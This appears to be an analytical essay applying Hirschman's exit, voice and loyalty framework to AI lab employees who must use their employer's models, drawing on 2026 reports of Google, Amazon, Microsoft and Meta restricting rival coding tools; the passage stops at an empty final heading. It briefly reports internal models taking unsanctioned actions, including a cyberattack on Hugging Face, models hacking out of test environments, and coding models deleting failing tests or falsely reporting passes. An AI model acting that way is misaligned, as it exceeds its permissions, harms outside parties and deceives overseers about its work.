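# Exit versus voice for employees using their own lab's AI models

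## What are exit, voice and loyalty, and why apply them to AI companies?

Employees of AI companies do much of their work with their employer's own models. When a model misbehaves, an employee can complain to the colleagues who trained it but cannot easily leave. A paying customer can complain too, but it is easier to cancel and buy from someone else. Which does more to correct the model, employees' complaints or the loss of customers?

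The usual terms for this sort of question come from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which is about how firms, organisations and states decline and sometimes recover. Exit means ceasing to use a product, or leaving an organisation, because its quality has fallen. Voice means any attempt to change an objectionable state of affairs instead of escaping it, such as petitioning the manager, appealing over the manager's head or protesting to stir up the public. Hirschman had railways, schools and political parties in mind, but his theory applies wherever a supplier's product can get worse and some people mind when it does.

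The suppliers here are frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The quality of their product here means model behaviour, or how a model acts in use, including its honesty, its tone, and whether it follows instructions or takes shortcuts. A coding model that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug has a behaviour problem, however capable it is. The standard measure of customers' exit is churn, the share of paying customers who leave in a given period. If 30 of 1,000 subscribers cancel in a month, monthly churn is 3 percent.

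### The market case for optimism

Some people expect exit to have the most influence on AI companies. *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that market forces and regulation will probably shape the values of future AI systems more than the developers' own values will, because companies usually cater to what customers want and those that don't lose out to competitors that do. The argument rests on a large assumption, that someone has solved the technical problems of alignment and companies know how to make a model behave as they intend. It therefore covers only what companies will want to build.

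*Want to win the AGI race?* extends the commercial argument to the technical problem of alignment. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) If buyers demand confidence that a model is safe, a company that cannot supply that confidence cannot sell the model widely, and alignment may become the bottleneck. The post's example is a hypothetical GPT-7 that nobody can rely on to obey the law. No company could deploy it across the economy, so the race to build AGI would itself give companies a reason to work on alignment.

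*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to argue that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models also seem better at following users' intentions most of the time. But the consequences can be more severe when such a model does depart from those intentions.

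The market argument depends on several steps. A customer has to notice the bad behaviour, have a better alternative, and switch to it. The company then has to notice the lost revenue, work out that the behaviour caused it, and know how to fix it. But a lab's employees don't pay to use its models, so the company loses no revenue if they stop using them. They often can't switch to a rival's models either, because their employer restricts it.

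Employees are few compared with customers, but they encounter some faults before any customer can. Nolan reports that models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. An unreleased model has no paying customers to lose, so any market pressure to fix it comes from the company's fears about what will happen after release. Until then, something else has to prompt corrections, and complaints from staff are an obvious candidate.

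### Lapses that a firm can repair

Hirschman started from the idea that firms slip all the time, often for accidental reasons, and that many of them could recover. In these cases, costs and technology haven't fundamentally changed. Managers have been careless, and they could restore the old quality if they turned their attention to it. Many economists at the time took less interest in such lapses because they assumed that a better firm would take a failed firm's customers, leaving society no worse off. Hirschman thought it was wasteful to let a firm collapse when it could recover, so he wanted to know what gets managers' attention in time.

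Hirschman's assumption that lapses are repairable matters a good deal when the product is an AI model. Suppose a change in training makes a model more flattering than its predecessor. The company still has the older version and can compare the two, so this looks like a repairable lapse. But if nobody yet knows how to train a fault out of any model, many customers might leave over it and employees might complain about it daily, and the company would know about the problem but still be unable to fix it.

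### The management reaction function

Suppose, then, that a firm's product gets worse while its price stays the same. Some customers leave and revenue falls. Hirschman's management reaction function relates the size of that fall to what managers do about it:

1. After a small loss of revenue they do nothing, because they don't notice it among the ordinary ups and downs of trade.
2. After a medium loss they realise that something is wrong, look for the cause and restore quality.
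3. After a very large loss there is again no recovery. The firm goes under before any remedy can take effect.

Managers repair the product only when the firm loses a share of revenue large enough for them to notice but small enough for the firm to survive.

Some customers are alert and leave as soon as quality drops, while others are inert and stay, at least for a while. If all customers spend the same amount, *L* is the share who are alert. In an invented example, *a* is 5 percent and *b* is 40 percent. If 2 percent of customers are alert, managers never find out about the problem and the product stays bad. If 60 percent are alert, the firm goes bankrupt before it finishes the repair. If 15 percent are alert, managers find out, and the other 85 percent keep paying while the firm fixes the problem.

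This is why Hirschman wanted a mix of alert and inert customers. The alert ones show the firm that something is wrong, and the inert ones give it the time and money to fix it. This conclusion is slightly odd, because competition is supposed to depend on well-informed buyers who switch at once. But Hirschman argued that if every buyer did this, firms would fail over faults they could have fixed.

For an AI company, *a* depends heavily on measurement. Subscribers leave every month because of the price, a rival's new release, or the end of the project they needed the model for. Departures over behaviour have to stand out from these before anyone acts on them. A fault that raises monthly churn from 3 percent to 3.2 percent could easily be mistaken for noise, even if the people who left were quite sure why they were leaving.

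Employees don't enter this calculation. If every employee of a lab stopped using its model tomorrow, *L* would still be zero. Managers would presumably notice through some channel other than revenue, but Hirschman's function has no term for that channel.

### What each signal tells managers

Exit takes little effort. A subscriber can cancel with a click, without having to explain the decision or persuade anyone. Managers then see the effect in the accounts, which they already watch. Hirschman (2018), in *Exit and Voice*, an entry for a dictionary of economics, calls exit powerful but indirect and somewhat blunt. People who leave usually have no interest in improving what they have left, so managers learn that something is wrong but have to guess what.

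Voice has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Someone who complains can describe the fault, say when it began and attach an example, which for an AI model may be the whole conversation in which it went wrong. But complaining takes time and effort. Hirschman grants that the burden on one person will often outweigh any benefit that person could expect from complaining, and that critics may expose themselves to reprisals. Complaints often need several people to organise before they have much effect, and each of them may prefer to let the others do it. Even then, management can ignore a complaint more easily than it can ignore lost revenue.

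Hirschman takes up the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell's distinction between vertical voice, which people address to those in charge, and horizontal voice, which is criticism they exchange among themselves. Horizontal voice needs little organising. Engineers use it when they grumble to each other about a model in a chat channel, whereas a written report to the team that trained the model is vertical voice. Hirschman thought that managers often respond to horizontal voice without waiting for vertical voice, because they can't help noticing the mood around them. That seems especially likely in a company where the people who train the model share chat channels with the people who grumble about it.

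Customers, at least, do seem to use voice more when quality falls. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) found that the volume of tweets to major US airlines rose when quality dropped. They model voice as part of a continuing relationship between a firm and its consumers. That relationship gives an airline a reason to answer a complaint, because the traveller may buy another ticket. An employee who complains about her company's model has no similar purchase to make, so the company would need a different reason to listen to her.

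Customers of AI companies also use voice, which can convey much more than a cancellation. For example, in August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older GPT-4o. Users protested within hours, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. Earlier research had applied Hirschman's terms to social media platforms, and Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the protest on X. About 13 percent of the posts described reliance on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes, and about 27 percent described an emotional bond with it. Many users disliked GPT-5's manner, and some paying customers objected most to not being given a choice. OpenAI could have learned none of this from its cancellation rate, which would not even have distinguished users who missed a companion from users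 whose work routines had been disrupted.

The episode is weaker evidence that voice works on its own. The protesters included paying customers, who could cancel, and at least one post suggested moving to Google's Gemini, so the complaints carried a threat of exit. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, which may not represent ChatGPT's users in general. A company that mistakes loud complaints for widespread ones may change its model in ways that most users never asked for.

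### The Nigerian railways

Hirschman came to the theory through a case in which neither exit nor voice worked. In the 1960s he was studying development projects in poorer countries, and the Nigerian railways puzzled him. They were losing freight to trucks even over distances where rail should have a clear advantage, such as the 800 miles or so that peanuts had to travel from the north of the country to the ports. The railways stayed bad for years, even though vigorous competition should have forced them to improve.

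His explanation had two parts. The state owned the railways, and their managers could count on the treasury to cover losses, so losing a customer did them little harm. In the terms above, *a* was so high that exit never reached it. The trucks also drew away the shippers who cared most about good service. Without trucks, those shippers would have complained loudly to the ministry, so their exit removed the people most likely to use voice.

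Hirschman concluded from this that competition can help a bad supplier by giving its most troublesome customers somewhere else to go. The result depends on managers not feeling the loss of revenue, and managers at most private firms do feel it. A lab's managers feel it when subscribers cancel, but they lose no revenue when their own engineers switch to a rival's model. In that one respect, they are closer to the managers of the Nigerian railways. The railway case alone cannot show whether keeping the engineers from switching would make their complaints more effective.

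Loyalty is an attachment to an organization that makes a person stay longer than its quality would justify. Hirschman valued it because it delays exit and leaves time for voice, although loyal people can also stay and keep quiet.

### Leaving the model and leaving the job

A subscriber can leave an AI company only as a user, but an employee who uses its model can leave as a user or as a worker. User exit means switching to another model, and job exit means resigning. Resigning is a far greater sacrifice for her, and the company loses a skilled worker rather than a user of its product.

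Job exit is the more visible kind. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a long public post saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, was acting responsibly. He had spent three years at the two companies researching how to train models. Nolan reports that two of Coxon's colleagues then publicly backed parts of what he had said and kept their jobs. Coxon combined exit with voice, while his colleagues used only voice, as did the more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs who had signed a letter that July calling for tools to slow down automated AI development.

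Most of this concerned the companies' direction. Coxon objected to a race towards superintelligence, and a better-behaved model might not have kept him. One of the two colleagues, Samuel Marks, did raise model behaviour, pointing to models from several developers that had hacked their way out of test environments. But it is usually hard to tell whether someone resigned over how a model behaves unless they say so.

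Unlike with a cancelled subscription, the effect of a resignation also depends on who leaves. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes, among other things, looking for leverage over Google's contracts with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The author reasoned that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, might listen to a few hard-to-replace people who were ready to quit, and then that one person might be enough if it was Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist. But the author conceded that even Dean could not constantly get his way by threatening to quit.

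User exit is much easier where the employer allows it, but employers often don't. In spring 2026, Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding* relayed a Bloomberg report that Google, citing security, barred most of its employees from rival coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, though they could ask for exceptions. Some Google DeepMind engineers did have Claude, and the unequal access caused friction. Several DeepMind engineers threatened to leave the company over a proposal to take Claude away from everybody, according to Shopifreaks' *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding* (2026). They were using the threat of job exit, which is a form of voice until somebody leaves, to protect their user exit. By September, Google was widening access to Claude for internal coding while keeping Gemini as its primary model, according to Abdullahi's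 *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default* (2026).

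## Can employees of AI companies switch to a rival's model?

Whether an employee can switch depends on her employer, her team and the date. Google and Amazon loosened their rules during 2026, while Microsoft and Meta tightened theirs.

Most of the rules concern coding tools, which are separate from the models they use. Claude Code, for example, is a program that sends an engineer's instructions and parts of her code to one of Anthropic's Claude models, then carries out the edits and commands the model returns. OpenAI's Codex does much the same with OpenAI's models. An employer can block such a program but still allow its model, or build its own program that uses a rival's model. An engineer who is tired of a model's habits needs a different model, and changing only the program may not help her much.

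### Google

By April 2026, Google had barred its employees from using rival coding tools, though it exempted some DeepMind engineers. Business Insider's *A new fault line has emerged inside Google* reported that those engineers had received Claude within the previous few months, and that Google was adding to the tension by pressing more of its employees to use AI.

Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) came out the same month and described leaders who were anxious about losing the race in coding tools. In the full article, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star carried, three former employees said that the DeepMind teams using Claude Code included those working on internal applications, open source models and Gemini itself. Engineers elsewhere at Google had to use Gemini, and one former employee said that engineers who wanted an exception had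 to demonstrate a business case.

Several DeepMind engineers reportedly threatened to resign over a proposal to take Claude away from everybody. According to Shopifreaks, the proposal came up in discussions inside Google about how to equalise access. It would have made every engineer equally dependent on Google's own models, including those whose work Google least wanted to slow down.

Some of Google's leaders denied that the company was cut off from outside models. On 13 April Steve Yegge, a programmer who had spent about 13 years at Google, posted on X what he said were the views of a friend who worked there. The friend had claimed that some staff couldn't use Claude Code because the company saw it as "the enemy", and that Gemini wasn't yet good enough for the most demanding work. In the argument that followed, covered in VentureBeat's *Google leaders including Demis Hassabis push back*,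 Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, called the post "completely false". Addy Osmani, a director at Google Cloud AI, replied that people at Google could even use Anthropic's models on Vertex, Google's cloud platform for AI models.

Osmani's reply may not contradict the reports of a bar, because he was talking about Anthropic's models, while Bloomberg's sources were talking about tools such as Claude Code and Codex. He may also have had the exceptions in mind. Hassabis's denial is harder to interpret, because Yegge's post was mostly about how much Google's engineers used AI at all. Business Insider and Bloomberg each had several sources, whereas Yegge had one friend. There was probably a general bar with a fair number of exceptions.

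Google relaxed the rule in September. Abdullahi reports that engineers can now use Claude Opus 5 through Antigravity, Google's own coding platform, and that a spokesperson confirmed some outside models are available for specialised work. IT之家's *谷歌调整内部政策，允许全体工程师使用Anthropic Claude* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's report, adds that the change covers engineers across the company and gives each of them a quota. Before that, only some people working on high-priority projects had permission outside DeepMind.

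A quota on Claude gives a Google engineer only a temporary exit from Gemini. She has to return when her allowance runs out, so she will probably save Claude for the tasks Gemini handles badly. If Google tracks those tasks, it could learn where Gemini is weak without anyone having to complain.

### Amazon

Amazon's dispute lasted about six months. In November 2025, the company circulated a memo suggesting that engineers use Kiro, the coding tool it released that July, over other companies' products. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) reported that Amazon would keep supporting the outside tools already in use but did not plan to add others, which seemed to rule out Codex and Claude Code.

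By February 2026, Amazon engineers were objecting openly. About 1,500 employees endorsed formally adopting Claude Code in one internal forum thread, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code* (2026), which summarised a Business Insider report. Amazon answered that it had no explicit ban on Claude Code, only stricter requirements for using it on production code, which goes into live products. In practice, teams needed formal approval to use outside tools for production code, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*. The engineers thought this was too restrictive and out of touch with how widely people already used such tools at work.

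They also made a commercial argument. Amazon sells its cloud customers access to Claude Code through Bedrock, its service for running AI models, and engineers found it awkward to promote a tool they couldn't freely use themselves. Tangermann, in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*, quotes an employee who expected customers to ask why they should trust a tool that Amazon hadn't approved for its own staff. This argument was shrewder than saying Claude Code was nicer to use, because it gave managers a business reason to give in.

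In May 2026 Amazon gave in. Jim Haughwout, a vice president in charge of tools for its software developers, told staff that they could now use Claude Code and that Codex would follow the next week, both running on Bedrock. Tangermann attributes the decision to growing calls from employees. An Amazon spokesperson said instead that the company was making more tools available now that both ran on its cloud. That could explain the timing of Codex, but it explains Claude Code less well, because engineers were already complaining in February about having to sell it through Bedrock. The complaints probably had some effect, although Amazon was also competing with companies whose engineers could use whatever worked best.

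Amazon defended Kiro with usage figures throughout. It said about 70 percent of its software engineers had used Kiro at least once in January, and in May it said 83 percent were using it. Neither figure shows how many engineers would have chosen Kiro, because Amazon had been steering people towards it and the January figure includes engineers who used it only once that month.

The engineers wanted to stop using Kiro, but they may not have wanted to stop using any particular model. Kiro runs on Anthropic's Claude models. If Claude tended to delete failing tests, an engineer who moved from Kiro to Claude Code would probably have had the same problem, though the program makes some difference because it determines which instructions and files the model receives. A commenter on Slashdot said that Kiro's users could pick from several Claude models but couldn't pick Gemini or GPT. If that is right,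 Codex did more than Claude Code to help Amazon's engineers get away from a model they disliked.

Anthropic, not Amazon, trains Claude. An Amazon engineer who objected to Claude's behaviour could complain to the Kiro team, but that team could only adjust Kiro or pass the complaint on to Anthropic. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and presumably has some influence there. Even so, the Amazon case is better evidence of how engineers react to losing a choice of tools than of how they get their own lab's model corrected.

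### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft moved in the opposite direction in the same month. *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) cites a report by The Verge that Microsoft had begun cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences and moving engineers to its own tool, GitHub Copilot CLI. *AI大厂，正在互相设防* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese article on how the big AI companies began to guard against one another, says Claude Code had been popular inside Microsoft and suggests that the company wanted to control its costs and bring coding work back to its own products. As at Amazon, the engineers lost a tool, but this doesn't by itself show which models they could still use.

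The Verge reported on 10 June that Microsoft had limited employees' use of Claude Fable 5, a model for which Anthropic required some data retention. The limit applied while Microsoft's lawyers assessed the risk to customer data, internal code and confidential information.

On 29 June The Information reported, citing internal documents, that Meta had restricted the use of Claude and Codex for building AI models. Engineers doing other work, such as on Instagram's photo uploads, would presumably be unaffected.

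Google and Meta seem to restrict opposite groups. In April, the people building Gemini at Google could use Claude Code but most other engineers could not, while Meta's restriction applies to the people building models. Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which may have led to an understanding that Meta lacks, but that is a guess. The difference could affect how faults are found, because the people who train a model are best able to fix it. At Google, some of them could avoid Gemini in their own coding, so they had fewer chances to run into its faults.

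### Why companies restrict their own staff

Google's stated reason was security, though public reports don't explain its concerns in detail. The general worry is that a coding tool has to read code to be useful, and an outside tool usually sends that code to another company's servers. 虎嗅网 reports that in 2023 employees in Samsung's semiconductor division put source code and the contents of internal meetings into ChatGPT, after which Samsung temporarily barred staff from using such tools on company devices. Early monitoring by the company Cyberhaven found that 4.7 percent of employees had pasted sensitive company data into ChatGPT at least once, and that about 11 percent of what employees pasted was sensitive.

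A company with its own cloud can reduce this risk by offering the rival's model there. Amazon put both outside tools on Bedrock, and Google gives most of its engineers Claude through Antigravity. But Amazon was selling Claude Code on Bedrock while it restricted its own engineers' use of the tool, so security can't have been the only reason for the restriction.

The next obstacle is in the rival's contract, so an employer can't remove it alone. Under Anthropic's terms, as 虎嗅网 summarises them, customers may not use Claude's outputs to train models that compete with Anthropic's, or help anyone else to do so. OpenAI likewise forbids customers to use its services' outputs to develop competing models. Most businesses can ignore these clauses, but for a frontier lab they concern its main product, and it isn't obvious where they stop. A researcher who has Claude write ten thousand practice problems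 and then trains a new model on the answers has plainly broken them. It's less clear whether a colleague breaks them by asking Claude to fix a bug in the software that loads the training data. She has used Claude's output to help develop a competing model, but the model wasn't trained on that output.

The supplier can also enforce its terms against a whole company. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models in 2025, according to a Wired report cited by Bloomberg. A lab that depends on a rival's tool might reasonably set a broad internal rule on its use rather than risk one careless team losing access for everyone.

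Meta's documents show a related worry about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Meta worried that text or code from Claude and Codex could get into its training data, its evaluations or the software it uses to build models. If that happened, Meta would find it hard to prove that its own models hadn't learned from a competitor's. Labs are sensitive about this because distillation can happen on a very large scale. In a letter to the US Senate, Anthropic accused operators it linked to Alibaba of using nearly 25,000 fake accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026. An engineer who debugs her code with Claude isn't distilling it, but her employer still has a reason to keep the output out of its training pipeline.

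Amazon's memo gave a different kind of reason, telling engineers that "we use your feedback to aggressively improve" its tools. This practice is usually called dogfooding, or making your own staff use your product so that they find its faults before customers do. An engineer who switches to Claude Code stops running into Kiro's bugs and so stops reporting them. In Hirschman's terms, Amazon was limiting exit in the hope of getting more voice. Many employees did speak up, but the 1,500 people in the forum thread were asking for Claude Code.

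Sometimes an employee doesn't want to switch because her company's unreleased model is better than any alternative, and in that sense she is captive. Google's employees weren't in this position in April, when DeepMind's engineers believed that Anthropic's latest coding models outperformed Gemini, according to Android Authority. They could be later. According to Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*, Google was putting more emphasis on models for internal use, which have to learn from Google's own code. A model trained on that private code would have an advantage that even a generally more capable outside model couldn't easily match.

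Employees whose job is to test an unreleased model can't do that job with a rival's model, whatever the access rules are.

Finally, a company may allow an outside model but be unable to get enough of it. *Google reportedly capped Meta's use of Gemini AI for coding and chatbots* (Dent, 2026) reports that Google limited Meta's use of Gemini because it lacked the capacity to supply more, which delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects. A former employee told Bloomberg that Google's own engineers also often hit capacity limits on its internal coding tools. A company that can't fully supply its staff with its own model is unlikely to give them ample access to a rival's.

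### Partial exits

An employee who can't switch to a rival's model at work still has lesser options, such as staying on an older version of the company's own model. This avoids faults that a new release introduced, and it is what many ChatGPT users wanted when they asked for GPT-4o back. It doesn't help with faults that every version shares, and it lasts only as long as the company keeps the old version running. The company can also learn from employees who stay behind. If half of a lab's engineers refused to move to the new model, the people who trained it would presumably want to know why.

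She could also pay for a rival's model herself and use it at home. Comparing it with her employer's model would help her learn which faults are peculiar to her employer's and which ones all models have. But she most needs the alternative at work, and she can't put her employer's code into the rival's model without breaking the rules. Cyberhaven's figures suggest that some people in ordinary companies take the risk anyway. If people at an AI lab do the same, the lab's data leaks out and its managers don't learn that anyone was dissatisfied.

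Running an openly available model on the company's own machines avoids the leak. 虎嗅网 points out that this may satisfy the security department but not the engineers, who want the strongest and most convenient coding tool. An open model is also a poor substitute at a frontier lab, where the company's own model is likely to be better.

An employee can also do without AI. Yegge's friend thought that about 20 percent of Google's engineers refused to use it and another 60 percent mostly relied on simpler chat and coding assistants. These were one person's impressions, and Osmani replied that more than 40,000 Google software engineers used agentic coding tools, which carry out longer tasks with little supervision, every week. Bloomberg's sources were also worried about Google engineers who were struggling to adopt AI coding at all. Some may have been avoiding a bad tool, but others may just have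 found the change difficult.

Doing without AI is harder when managers track how much employees use it. At Google, AI usage counted in performance reviews, according to a former employee who spoke to Bloomberg, and 虎嗅网 reports that some engineers had specific targets. An engineer with such a target and no exception from the bar on rival tools had to use Gemini. IT之家 reports that this combination of policies made the frustration worse, since some staff were already unhappy with Gemini's limitations and could see colleagues on other teams using Claude.

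Angelo writes that companies, not only Google, are pushing employees to use as much AI as possible to get the productivity gains. But Meta, which couldn't buy all the Gemini capacity it wanted, has asked its staff to use tokens, the units of text used to meter model use, more sparingly.

Targets also make usage figures harder to interpret. A fall in usage suggests that something is wrong with a tool if people are free to ignore it. But when their performance reviews depend on using it, an engineer who distrusts the model may give it trivial jobs to keep her numbers up and do the important work by hand. Jaana Dogan, a software engineer at Google, made a similar objection during the argument over Yegge's post, saying that counting tokens is like judging a very good writer by the number of words she produces. Managers who rely on token counts could easily miss that people are avoiding the model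 for important work.

### From free choice to full captivity

The table ranks arrangements by how much freedom they gave an engineer at work, from most to least. The dates for Google, Microsoft and Meta are those of the news reports, so the rules themselves may be older.

| Degree of captivity | What an engineer can do | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Use any model for any work, without a ration | None of the four companies |
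| Managed choice | Use approved rival models through the employer's own platform, sometimes with a quota | Amazon from May 2026; Google from September 2026 |
| Choice by task | Use rival models, but not for building AI models | Meta from June 2026 |
| House tool by default | Use a rival's tool only with special permission or one of the few remaining licences | Amazon for production code, November 2025 to May 2026; most of Google in April 2026; Microsoft from May 2026 |
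| Full captivity | Use only the house model, and use it enough to meet a target | Google engineers in April 2026 who had a usage target and no exception |

Microsoft's place in the ranking is the least certain. The Verge reported the end of most licences and a limit on one Claude model, but it is unclear what else engineers can use. Amazon's engineers had to use a particular tool but were running a rival's model all along, so ranking by model alone would change their place. A single company can also occupy several rows. For example, a Gemini team member with Claude Code in April 2026 had more freedom than many engineers elsewhere in Google have now, if her access had no quota.

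Full captivity was therefore rare even at its height, and it was brief. Amazon's restrictions lasted about half a year, and Google's were gone, at least for engineers, within five months of the first reports. That leaves only a few short periods for studying how captive employees complain, and many of their complaints then were about the restrictions themselves.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't appear in the table because the rules they set for their own staff are separate from the contracts between companies. Anthropic cut off OpenAI in 2025, which made Claude harder for OpenAI's employees to use at work, whatever OpenAI would have allowed. But we can't infer from this whether they could use Gemini, or whether Anthropic's own engineers could use Codex.

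## Does being unable to leave make a complaint stronger or weaker?

When Amazon steered its engineers towards Kiro, it told them it wanted their feedback. Hirschman's theory gives that plan some support, because people who can't leave have more reason to complain, but also a reason for doubt, because managers have less to fear from them. Hirschman saw both effects and never settled which is larger.

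### Why captives might complain better

The argument that captivity makes complaints stronger has four premises:

1. The people who stay are the ones who complain, so closing the exits produces more complaints.
2. When a better substitute is available, the people who care most about quality leave first.
3. Those people would also have made the most useful complaints.
4. Managers act when complaints are numerous and useful.

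Hirschman treated voice as a residual of exit, meaning that anyone who is dissatisfied and stays might complain. If nobody can leave, complaints are the only signal left. Brian Barry, a political philosopher, objected in a 1974 review of the book that people who stay can also keep quiet. Suppose 100 engineers dislike a new model. If they are allowed to switch to another model, 40 do, and 15 of the other 60 complain. If they aren't allowed to switch, the number of complaints depends on what those 40 do. It rises to 35 if half of them complain, but stays at 15 if they all decide complaining is a waste of time.

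Those 40 matter out of proportion to their number, because they are probably the most demanding. Hirschman argued that the same fall in quality matters more to some customers than to others. Say a $20 monthly subscription gets worse, and a rival as good as the old version costs $60. A customer who would pay an extra $50 a month for the old quality will switch, because the rival costs only $40 more. A customer who would pay only an extra $5 will stay. But if the only alternative is cheaper and worse, the second customer may leave to save money, while the demanding one stays and has a strong reason to complain.

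Switching to another model takes engineers effort rather than money. At Google in April 2026, most of them had to make a business case for an exception, and those who did were probably the ones whose work suffered most from Gemini's faults. A lab whose own model is the best available shouldn't lose its most demanding engineers to other models this way. Every alternative is worse, so they stay whether or not the rules let them switch.

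It is less certain that the people who care most also complain best. An engineer who uses a model for demanding work sees more of its faults and can describe them precisely, but she may also have the least time to report them.

### The lazy monopoly

Economists usually worry that a monopoly will overcharge its customers. Hirschman also worried about the lazy monopoly, whose managers would rather have a quiet life than improve the product. Some competition suits these managers, as Hirschman had seen with the Nigerian railways, because it spares them a lot of criticism for a small loss of revenue. In a passage quoted by Washington Monthly, he wrote that such managers "may actually have an interest in creating some limited opportunities for exit" for people whose complaints would be uncomfortable.

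A lab that gives rival tools only to its most demanding engineers could unintentionally get the same result. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 engineers write most of the useful reports about the house model. The lab gives Claude to those 50, and within a month the reports are fewer and vaguer. The team that trains the house model could easily take this as a sign that the model has improved, although the other 950 are as unhappy as before.

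Google's exception for some DeepMind engineers looks a little like this, but Google more likely wanted to keep some of its most valuable staff productive. Nothing in the reports suggests that it wanted to quieten them. Some of those engineers also build Gemini. Someone who builds one model and uses another all day is well placed to say what the first one does badly, and has a reason to report it that a lazy monopoly's former customers lack.

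### Nowhere else to go

Hirschman applied his claim most boldly to political parties. In a standard model of two-party politics, both parties move towards the voter in the middle. Each can take the voters at its own edge for granted, because the other party is even further from what they want. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Government as economic actor* describes Hirschman's reply. He agreed that these voters had no exit, but he thought this made them influential, because they were "maximally motivated" to use every other means of stopping the party from doing things they hated.

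One of his examples was the Republican Party, which nominated Barry Goldwater for president in 1964 although he stood well to the right of the average voter. The party's captive members got the candidate they wanted, but he lost by a landslide. Similarly, a lab's captive engineers might complain loudly enough to get a model changed in ways that don't improve it for anyone else.

People who are motivated to complain also don't necessarily have the power to get a response. A party needs its committed members to canvass, give money and vote on nominations, and the Republicans may have listened to those members because they could withhold that support.

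### Why managers might ignore captives

Gans and colleagues quote Hirschman's own concession that the chance to leave makes people less willing to develop voice but better able to use it "with effect". A complaint from someone who can't leave is only a request, because it carries no threat of departure.

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) turned this into a formal game in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*. The players are a government and a citizen, but management and an employee fit the same roles. Suppose management switches its engineers to a model that is cheaper to run but more often falsely reports that its code has passed a test, so an engineer has to check everything it does. In the game, management gains 1 from the switch and the engineer loses 1.

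She can leave, complain or stay and say nothing. Clark and colleagues call the last of these loyalty, but it involves no attachment, so silence is a better name for it here. Three other quantities matter:

- *E* is what leaving is worth to her, compared with staying and putting up with the fault.
- *c* is what complaining costs her, which is always more than zero.
- *K* is what keeping her is worth to management. (Clark and colleagues write it as *L*.)

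If she complains, management either fixes the fault or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides whether to leave or stay.

| What happens | Employee's payoff | Management's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | *E* | 1 |
| She stays silent | 0 | 1 + *K* |
| She complains and management fixes the fault | 1 − *c* | *K* |
| She complains, management ignores her, and she leaves | *E* − *c* | 1 |
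| She complains, management ignores her, and she stays | −*c* | 1 + *K* |

To solve the game, start with the last decision and work backwards, since each player anticipates what the other will do next.

Suppose an engineer has no good alternative, so *E* is −0.5. Complaining lowers her payoff by 0.2, and management values her highly, with *K* at 3. If management ignores her complaint, she gets −0.7 by leaving and −0.2 by staying, so she stays. Management expects this and would ignore her, because it gets 4 by ignoring her and 3 by fixing the fault. She expects to be ignored, so she says nothing, which gets her 0 instead of the −0.2 she would get by complaining. Being highly valued doesn't help her, because when an employee will stay anyway, ignoring the complaint is worth exactly 1 more to management than fixing the fault, however large *K* is.

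Now the same engineer has a good outside job offer, so *E* is 0.5. If management ignores her, she gets 0.3 by leaving and −0.2 by staying, so she leaves. Because she would leave, management gets 3 by fixing the fault and only 1 by ignoring her, so it fixes the fault. Complaining therefore gets her 0.8, more than the 0.5 she'd get by leaving at once, so she complains.

The outside offer isn't enough by itself. If she is easy to replace, with *K* at 0.6, management would rather keep its gain of 1 and let her go. She knows this, so she leaves without complaining. She does the same if the offer is extremely good, say 0.9. Management would have given in to a complaint, but that would get her only 0.8.

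So management yields only if she is ready to leave (*E* is above 0) and it values keeping her more than it values what it gained (*K* is above 1).

### Two exits with different weaknesses

These conditions are hard to meet for either user exit or job exit. Where an employee may switch models, *E* is often above zero, but *K* is only the value to management of her continuing to use the house model, which may be small. For job exit, *K* can be enormous if she is a researcher who is hard to replace, but few faults are bad enough to make her leave.

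The game also implies that a threat to resign can work only in a limited range of cases. Suppose a fault bothers an engineer as much as losing $2,000 a year would. Her threat is credible only if she'd prefer her best outside job to her present job with the fault. But if she'd prefer the outside job even with the fault fixed, she'll leave whatever management does. Her complaint can therefore change the result only if the value she puts on the outside job falls within a range $2,000 wide, or slightly less once she counts the trouble of complaining. Few engineers are likely to be in that range at any given time. The range is much wider for a fault that spoils most of her working day or that she thinks is dangerous. The DeepMind engineers who threatened to resign over losing Claude stood to lose a tool they used constantly, which made their threat easier to believe than a threat over the model's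 tone would have been.

Full captivity may be rarer than it looks, though. Clark and colleagues define exit as accepting the change but altering one's behaviour to make the best of it, which includes working less hard. A voter who stays at home has exited in this sense, and so has an engineer who stops reporting bugs or does the important work by hand. If this makes her even slightly better off than carrying on as before, *E* is above zero, and her complaint carries some threat as long as management needs the effort she would withdraw. Hirschman's party members also had this kind of exit, since they could stop canvassing even though they had no other party to vote for.

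### When managers don't know who can leave

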